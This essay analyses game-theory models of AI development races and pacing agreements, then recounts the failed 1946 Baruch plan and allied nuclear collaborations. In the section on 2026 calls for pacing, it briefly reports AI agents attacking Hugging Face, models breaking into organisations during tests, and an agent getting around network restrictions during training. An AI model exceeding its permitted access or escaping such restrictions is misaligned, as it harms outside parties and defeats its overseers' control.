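Firms may race even when both prefer to slow down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth but still loses profit to a rival that is speeding ahead. It therefore loses (1 − g)α in growth, or 1 in the example, compared with 0.5 when both slow down.

In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course on its own. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Above 1, joint pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game.

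Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and a firm at the safety boundary has a small lead of 0.1. If the leader races, it gets 0.345 for each unit of current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it gets about 0.370 if its rival also slows on catching up, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader therefore does better to slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same, even though the danger is identical in both cases.

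Both firms can support restraint with the threat that if either stops pacing, both will race from then on. Oye described the same kind of threat between states. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the danger never exceeds what a firm loses by slowing alone.

Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. At g = 0.8, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms give up less by waiting. But restraint is much harder if the firms have gone far past the boundary. Their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety research to catch up means giving up growth while still running the risk. If the gap is large enough, the leader keeps racing. An agreement to slow down is therefore more likely to hold if the firms make it early.

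### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their released ones. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals only see what a firm has deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it cannot undo the lead.

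When the hazard is between the two thresholds, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the delay can be at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about 0.09. Above the upper threshold, the delay does not matter, because neither firm wants to race even if nobody is watching. Below the lower threshold, no amount of openness is enough to sustain pacing.

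Firms may thus gain from agreeing to reveal progress before they release anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This would shorten or remove the delay.

### Why information helps in one model and hurts in the other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns its rivals' capabilities and then makes a single choice about safety. If the race is close, it cuts safety, and nobody can respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other. A firm gains less from speeding up if it knows its rival will see this and speed up too.

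A firm that learns how capable its rival is also learns how close the race is, which can be a reason to cut corners. If the two have agreed on a speed, learning that the rival is keeping to it allows the firm to do the same. An outside evaluator would probably learn both things. Publishing that two companies were almost level might make both hurry if they had no agreement, but the same evaluator could hold an agreement together by confirming that neither company had broken it.

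Information is not always harmful, even in a race where everyone chooses once. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) drops the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, a lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness, m. If a state is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1 and 98 percent when m = 20.

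In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drastically reduce safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that public knowledge can also stop a state from wrongly believing that it is behind. The United States made this mistake during the missile gap.

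Nobody knows how decisive the race for advanced AI will be. If research involves a lot of luck and several approaches might work, openness about capabilities probably improves safety. If every developer already knows how to build advanced AI and only needs more computing power, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* fits better.

### States that are behind

Close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this depends on how capable the trailing state is and how hostile the rivals are. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time and can deploy a technology early or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the danger is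 lower while one side is clearly ahead.

When hostility is high, a state that is fairly close behind the leader gambles on a risky version of the technology to win. If it catches up, the danger falls because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare the trailing state to a runner who is just far enough behind to need a shortcut and close enough for one to work. China is close enough behind the United States to count as a capable follower. The effect of a wider American lead would depend on how much each country feared the other's success.

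They also found that safety research can backfire, because a state may respond to a somewhat safer technology by deploying a more powerful and more dangerous version than it would have risked before. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger. Safety research does not backfire in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms that pace stay at the boundary, and faster safety research only lets them move faster.

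*The IAEA Solution*, a related model, includes a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing, because either side can stop keeping its half if the other does.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

The models so far let developers choose from a range of speeds or safety levels, but governments may face a cruder choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can each either race to superintelligence or pause. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The result depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely.

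Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and small advantages matter a lot (the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1). The formulas then give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, which is again an assurance game. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

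An unequal race can leave the cautious side worse off. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it prefers to pause once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The follower does not pause until C passes about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, and that it is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The first claim is sound within their model, but two states that pause in the model still get superintelligence without any risk, and one of them still wins. This describes slow and careful development better than a ban. The states also choose only once, as the paper acknowledges, so neither can respond if the other ends its pause.

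The evidence for growing fear consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. It does not show how any government would weigh loss of control against victory over its main rival. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

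### How people play race games

These models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how 338 people actually chose in a simple online race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and also earned more points immediately.

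A race lasted nine rounds on average, but players did not know when it would end. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose all its points. The chance of this rose with its share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7. But each player still had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe, because in a nine-round race, a player who did so once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, so racing did not leave them worse off than playing safe.

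The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured before the race, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The paper's title gives falling behind more weight than the evidence supports.

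People's behaviour also differed from the theory. The main theoretical benchmark in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) predicts that people will choose Unsafe 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. Participants behaved about the same at both levels, and across all groups they chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. A noisier version of the theory fits better, but it gives less reason to expect that people will suddenly become careful when the danger rises.

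Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the same game. Their rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for one of OpenAI's models to 83 percent for one of Google's, so the models are a poor substitute for human participants.

Because the risk in the experiment fell only on the winner, the results cannot show how people behave when one side's carelessness could ruin both, which is the main concern with advanced AI. They do offer some support for the idea that restraint depends on what a rival does, but people can copy a rival's careless move as easily as a careful one.

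### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Amodei argued in an essay that companies should slow down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Amodei's proposal is close to what pacing means in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they published later that month with the essay in mind.

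Statements like these are easy to make, even for a company that intends to keep racing. They could still matter if the danger is in the range where firms will slow down only if they expect others to. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators inside the companies is more substantial because it deals with hidden progress. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

Both companies had already paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training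 and using its most capable models after one of its agents got around network restrictions during training.

Each company paused after problems with its own systems, and neither made its pause conditional on what the other did, so these pauses are not the joint restraint described in the model. The companies may now think the danger is so high that slowing down alone is worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that an incident brings lawsuits, investigations and lost customers to the company responsible. Fudenberg and Koh leave out these private losses, since the only disaster in their model hits both firms equally. Better evidence of joint restraint would be a company with no recent incident slowing down because a rival had slowed down.

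### Does restraint protect incumbents?

Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this objection. Joint pacing raises both firms' expected profits, from about 0.345 to 0.4 in the example, and companies that agree to limit competition to increase their profits closely resemble a cartel. The model counts only the firms' profits, so it leaves out any benefit to customers from faster progress.

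Pacing, however, does not protect the leader from the firm behind it, because the leader slows down while the follower develops at full speed until they are level. A rule that limited how far anyone could go beyond what safety research can handle would leave newcomers just as free to catch up, whereas an expensive licence that only the largest companies could afford would hold them back. The objection is therefore much stronger against some forms of regulation than against others.

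A model of two firms leaves out the harder problem of newcomers. The danger depends on the most capable system anywhere, so a third developer that refuses to slow down can make the others' restraint useless once it overtakes them. The companies that slow down would need to bring it into their agreement or have a government restrain it, and the critics fear the second option.

A foreign developer is even harder to restrain. American companies with a six-month lead would lose it in about a year if they slowed to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed. After that, going slowly would no longer reduce the danger. This is why Amodei tied any slowdown to the lead over China.

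## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and hand the industry that made them to an international authority, provided no other country built any. Countries would have run that industry jointly, as a monopoly. By the end of the year the talks had failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about later technologies, and they find it amazing that the idea got as far as it did.

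In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr unsuccessfully urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. In December 1945, after the bombing of Japan made the subject public, Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, then asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls the United States would need.

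### Why inspectors were not enough

Acheson's committee gave the work to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who also headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer and executives from three large industrial companies. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It first considered the obvious plan, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check that it keeps the promise, but unanimously rejected it.

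The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would not work, mainly because atomic power and atomic bombs depend on the same mines, the same enrichment plants and much the same reactors. Peaceful and military programmes look alike until a late stage, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with its material. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research could not recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Each country's suspicion of the others would also give it a reason to start a secret programme.

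Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium for bombs, and be the only body to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and could run small research reactors and some power stations under licence.

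Giving the Authority the sole right to mine uranium would make an inspector's job much easier. Any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner wanted the uranium for, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants thought this was manageable because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and rich deposits occur in relatively few places. The Authority's own research would also attract able people and keep them up to date.

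The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not expect a United Nations guard to be able to stop a country from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. Instead, it proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance". Seizing a plant would be an unmistakable warning, and the other powers would have plants of their own to fall back on. The response to a seizure would in effect be a new arms race, though one with a more equal start. One weakness of this arrangement was that it would put the means of making bombs into countries that did not have them. The warning might also be short, since the American delegate later estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

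The plan also had a more embarrassing technical weakness. The consultants wanted to leave about half of any future atomic power in national hands, which was safe only if the Authority could supply "denatured" fuel that was useless for bombs. They admitted that a country could remove the denaturant, but thought that making a few weapons from one power station's fuel might take two or three years. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after the government published the report. By 9 April, according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves had called together leading scientists from the project to assess how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing was speculative and has not worked out. Without it, the Authority would have had to run or closely watch nearly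 all atomic power, making an ambitious plan even more intrusive.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and he used his authority to alter it. He kept the Atomic Development Authority and the idea of a clear danger signal, but his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), emphasized punishment most. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from them.

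Baruch also left more of the industry in private hands. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining, while he wanted it to own or manage only what was dangerous to world security and to license or inspect the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he insisted on surveying Soviet resources first. His speech calls for a survey of the whole world's uranium and thorium, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would also have started with raw materials, so this was a smaller change than the other two.

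Baruch's demand to limit the veto caused the most trouble. Time's *international faces to the sun*, a press report from that month, describes delegates privately calling the clause "unrealistic". Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought it was pointless because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other powers could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The Soviet Union still had reason to keep its veto. The United States and its allies had most of the votes in the United Nations, and although a veto could not have stopped an American attack, it could have denied the attack legal authority. Baruch was therefore demanding a painful concession from the Soviet Union that would have gained the United States little. He had also told the American public that the concession was essential,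 which left him little room to drop it.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order of steps in the American one. Every party would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. The plan included no international authority to own mines and plants. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would see that countries kept the agreement. The Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would supervise both committees, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

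The Soviet plan was close to the scheme that Lilienthal's consultants had considered and rejected. It had the additional flaw that a government caught secretly building a bomb would be responsible for prosecuting itself. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept the plan, but wanted good publicity and perhaps also information about the American programme.

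### Who gives up what first?

Neither side could meet all its obligations at once, so any agreement had to work in stages. The table shows what each side would have given up at each stage, and what it would have had left if the process had stopped there. The first four rows follow the order that Acheson's committee and Baruch outlined, though both left much of the detail to later negotiation.

| Stage | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up | If the process stops here |
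|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: talks | Some secret theory | Nothing | The US keeps its monopoly, but a Soviet bomb may come up to a year sooner |
| Survey and control of uranium | Most of its other scientific secrets and control of its uranium | The location and control of its uranium | The US has bombs and plants, and knows much more about Soviet territory |
| Transfer of plants | Ownership of its plants, and its industrial know-how | The right to build its own plants | The US has bombs, and each country can seize the plants on its soil |
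| End of bomb-making | Its bombs and their design | Nothing more | Neither has bombs, and the Authority's plants are spread among several countries |
| Soviet plan: disarmament first | Its bombs, within three months | A promise not to build any | The US has plants and know-how, and the Soviet Union may have a secret programme |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have been worst off at the second stage. Wallace told Truman that it had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet Union could not take back this information once it had shared it, and the information was militarily useful. American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, while several American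 generals and journalists favoured a preventive attack. A survey of Soviet uranium could have helped the planners find targets. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

The Soviet order put the risk on the United States, which would have lost its weapons at once while knowing almost nothing about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. American officials also counted on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. They overlooked that the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, which was a point in favour of the Soviet order. The real American advantage was in plants and experience, which the country would have kept for a while. But destroying the bombs under supervision would have revealed how few there were, which was one of the government's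 most closely guarded secrets.

Payoffs like those in the assurance game show how much trust either order of the stages required. Suppose the Soviet Union values the completed plan at 4, staying out at 2, and joining a plan that the United States leaves unfinished at 0. If p is the chance that the United States completes its part, joining is worth 4p on average, so the Soviet Union should join only if p is at least a half. If an unfinished plan would also expose it to attack, lowering that value from 0 to −4, p must be at least three quarters. If the stages were reversed, the United States would face the same problem.

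Jervis's remedy for such cases was to divide a bargain into small steps. This works for things countries can hand over gradually, such as warships, but less well when one early step, such as admitting foreign geologists, reveals most of what a state wants to hide. (A later section explains why monitoring is so often dangerous to the state that allows it.) Lilienthal's consultants saw that the order of steps might decide whether governments accepted their plan, but they treated it as a separate question from whether the plan would work and left it to negotiators. They had worked out an arrangement that would be fairly stable once an Authority existed, but had not found a safe way to reach that point.

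### The conditions around the talks

The American monopoly made both governments less willing to compromise. Groves usually predicted that it would last 20 years. He was relying partly on a secret effort, which had grown out of wartime cooperation with Britain, to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97 percent of world output. Many officials also thought the Soviet Union was too poor and backward to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy's yearly output was roughly 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so a lack of money alone would not have prevented a Soviet bomb.

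On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test its effect on warships. It exploded another on 25 July. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as a product of rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted a larger share of atomic weapons. The timing may therefore have had little to do with diplomacy, but the tests were a poor background for an offer to disarm.

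The Soviet Union did not slow its work on a bomb for the talks either. Stalin had been fully committed to building one since August 1945, and Soviet intelligence had collected American secrets during the war. In February 1946 news reports revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States, and American support for sharing control of atomic energy fell sharply. Disputes over Poland, Iran and Turkey made each government more suspicious of the other. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, but then attacked the plan and Baruch at the General Assembly.

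On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as a rejection, since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Five days earlier, Soviet physicists in Moscow had started their country's first nuclear reactor.

### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

One explanation for the failure is that Stalin would have refused any American offer. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. The documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a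 bomb.

However, Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own bomb. If so, Stalin was behaving like a player in an assurance game who is sure that the other side will race. He might have behaved the same way if he had wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, and the evidence does not show which was true. Gromyko's account is also weak support for either explanation, because he was a loyal Soviet diplomat recalling events four decades later. We can say with confidence only that Stalin would not have accepted the terms he was offered.

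### Did the Americans want a refusal?

A second explanation is that the United States designed its terms to be unacceptable to the Soviet Union. The historian Shane Maddock raises the possibility that Baruch meant his plan as propaganda from the start. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. They were also eager for the Soviet Union to get the blame if the talks failed.

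But this does not show that they wrote the plan to have it refused. Baruch seems to have believed it was the most the United States could safely offer, and his vanity and concern for private business explain some of his changes equally well. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report were sincere, yet the consultants' plan would also have let the United States keep making bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory. If sincere people proposed nearly the same order of steps, bad faith cannot be the whole reason for it.

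According to Zaidi and Dafoe, some American officials supported international control because they believed in it, others because they wanted to be seen doing something about a popular fear, and Byrnes partly because he wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. They argue that pragmatic officials are valuable allies because they have influence, but tend to drop the idea as soon as circumstances change. Truman was interested at first but had given up by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch was presenting the plan. Even Oppenheimer later asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal for international control just before he retired, when it carried little risk for him.

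### Was any order of steps safe?

The third explanation is that the order of the stages made any deal unsafe, whatever the two governments wanted. Unlike the others, it explains why the honest version of the American plan had the same flaw as Baruch's. Zaidi and Dafoe count this problem among the "fundamental structural" obstacles, and they doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have succeeded. They think a fair exchange would have been easier if the two countries had been about equally strong in both atomic and conventional forces.

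But the order of steps was probably not the only obstacle, because the two governments did not bargain over it. The Soviet Union could have offered to open some mines in return for an early halt to American bomb-making. The Americans could have named a date for the halt, which Acheson's committee had deliberately left open. Instead, Baruch concentrated on the veto and Gromyko on immediate disarmament. By the summer of 1946, neither government seems to have wanted an agreement enough to look for a safer way to reach one.

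Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. This is probably right for the second half of 1946, but less certain for the autumn of 1945, before the spy scandal and the worst of the disputes over Iran and Turkey. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died then, his successors might have been more accommodating. Nobody can test such a claim, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have only one case to study. They also rely heavily on American sources, especially one history by Gregg Herken, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Their account of why the United States lost interest is therefore much better supported than their account of what the Soviet Union would have accepted.

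### Secrecy and public opinion

The officials who debated whether to give up the bomb often did not know basic facts about it. An American war plan of January 1946 assumed a supply of 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, disagreed with Groves about how soon the Soviet Union could find enough good uranium, but the secrecy rules prevented a proper argument. Groves could end most disputes by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy led to bad decisions and gave great power to the people who controlled the information.

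This is one of the better-supported findings, because the mistakes are on record. Secrecy did not even work consistently. In August 1945, Groves backed publishing an official account of the Manhattan Project, wrongly expecting it to be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

American public opinion pushed Truman to commit to international control in 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything in return. A few months later, fear of spies made any sharing of atomic knowledge politically dangerous. The public's views were also hard to turn into policy. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. In October, 67 percent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent favoured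 control through the Security Council. Many people believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although much of the basic science was public and the hard part was building the factories.

Zaidi and Dafoe give good examples of politicians reacting to the public, such as Baruch's obsession with small changes in support for his plan, but it is less clear how much this affected the outcome. A more enthusiastic American public might have kept the talks going longer, but it could not have given Stalin a reason to open Soviet uranium mines to an international authority.

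### The Soviet test

The commission's discussions continued after the vote with no real prospect of agreement. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, about 16 years sooner than Groves had predicted. Bush and Conant had come much closer. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme, they warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The test also ended the American monopoly, which was the main thing the United States had been offering to give up in 1946.

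## What happened when states built nuclear technology together?

The bomb that the United States offered to give up in 1946 came out of a joint project with Britain and Canada. Other groups of states have since developed nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel together, nearly always as allies. Most of the weapons partnerships were short, and they usually ended when the member that knew the most no longer needed the others.

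### The United States, Britain and Canada

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. Britain began the first project to design a bomb in 1941, but it could not spare the money and labour for huge plants during the war. On 19 August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to pool the two countries' work.

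Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) sets out the terms on which Britain and the United States would develop the bomb together. Neither country would use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project. Scientists working on the same research problem would share everything, but officials would decide case by case what to share about designing and running large plants. Churchill gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. Britain was therefore a junior partner from the start, with no firm right to the industrial knowledge it would need to make a bomb at home.

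In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it, but it lasted less than two years. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how it broke down. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials hesitated to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to American help. Truman replied that he had only meant to share basic science, and that nobody had told him the statement meant anything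 more.

The talks on international control made the dispute with Britain worse. A new agreement with Britain would have had to go on a public register at the United Nations, and American officials did not want to reveal a private nuclear partnership while proposing a worldwide one. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which sharply restricted what the United States could share even with its wartime partners. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret Quebec Agreement when they voted on the act.

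Britain still had uranium ore that the United States wanted. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally, which left Britain with more than it could use and the American programme short. In January 1948 they made a new arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and Britain information in nine agreed areas. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so the United States no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. Arneson admits that even in the nine areas the United States shared less than Britain would have liked.

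Britain tested its own fission bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. On 3 July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. The United States shared most freely once Britain could manage without American help, because by 1958 Britain had something to offer in exchange and the McMahon Act had already failed to prevent a British bomb.

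### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union gave China much more nuclear help than the United States gave Britain after the war. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese archives to argue that Khrushchev mainly wanted political support in return. In 1954, during the struggle to succeed Stalin, he agreed to help China with peaceful atomic energy. Soviet specialists built a research reactor and a particle accelerator near Beijing, and Mao intended from the start to build on this help to make a bomb. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated senior colleagues who opposed him, and Mao quickly backed him. In an accord signed on 15 October, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for making bomb-grade uranium, and sample missiles.

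The Soviet Union limited the help it gave China. Soviet specialists could lecture only on their own part of a bomb designed in 1951, and the first missiles to arrive in quantity were a type the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran China's weapons research, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind. This is an example of concern about relative gains between allies, in which the leader helps but tries to keep its lead.

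In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting its ally, the Soviet Union. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. During the fighting an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. China put off Soviet requests to examine it, and when the missile arrived in the Soviet Union, its guidance sensor was missing.

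Soviet officials then found reasons to delay sending the model bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom, then complained that it was not secure enough. The model sat in guarded railway cars for months. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote that it could not send the model for now, because the West might find out, which would harm the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. This was a convenient excuse, but probably also a real concern. As in 1946, talks with an adversary had hindered sharing with an ally. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China.

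The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear plants and other facilities, but only nine were complete that September. In July 1959 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had said China would start again from the beginning and take eight years to build a bomb. China exploded one on 16 October 1964, a little more than five years later. The project's code name, 596, stood for June 1959, the month of the Soviet letter.

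Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested a bomb by 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims that the help saved China at least 15 years, and argues that it was a hindrance in the longer term. Both draw on the same technical study, which found that the Soviet Union was generous with some things, such as the research reactor, but held back key parts of the uranium enrichment process. Calling the help a hindrance goes too far, since it gave China trained people and the beginnings of a whole industry, but China solved some of the hardest problems alone. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called the Soviet refusal to provide the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China and left the Soviet Union without leverage.

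### France, West Germany and Italy

A third partnership barely started. On 28 November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret protocol that opened the way to making nuclear weapons together. A few weeks later they told their allies that they had arranged "close co-operation" in arms research and production, according to CVCE's *Extract from minutes of the 108th meeting of the WEU Council*.

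France, West Germany and Italy had different reasons to sign. France was already working on a bomb and would benefit from more money and expertise. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but that did not rule out a share in weapons made elsewhere. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, thinks Italy mostly wanted to push the United States into sharing control of its own weapons.

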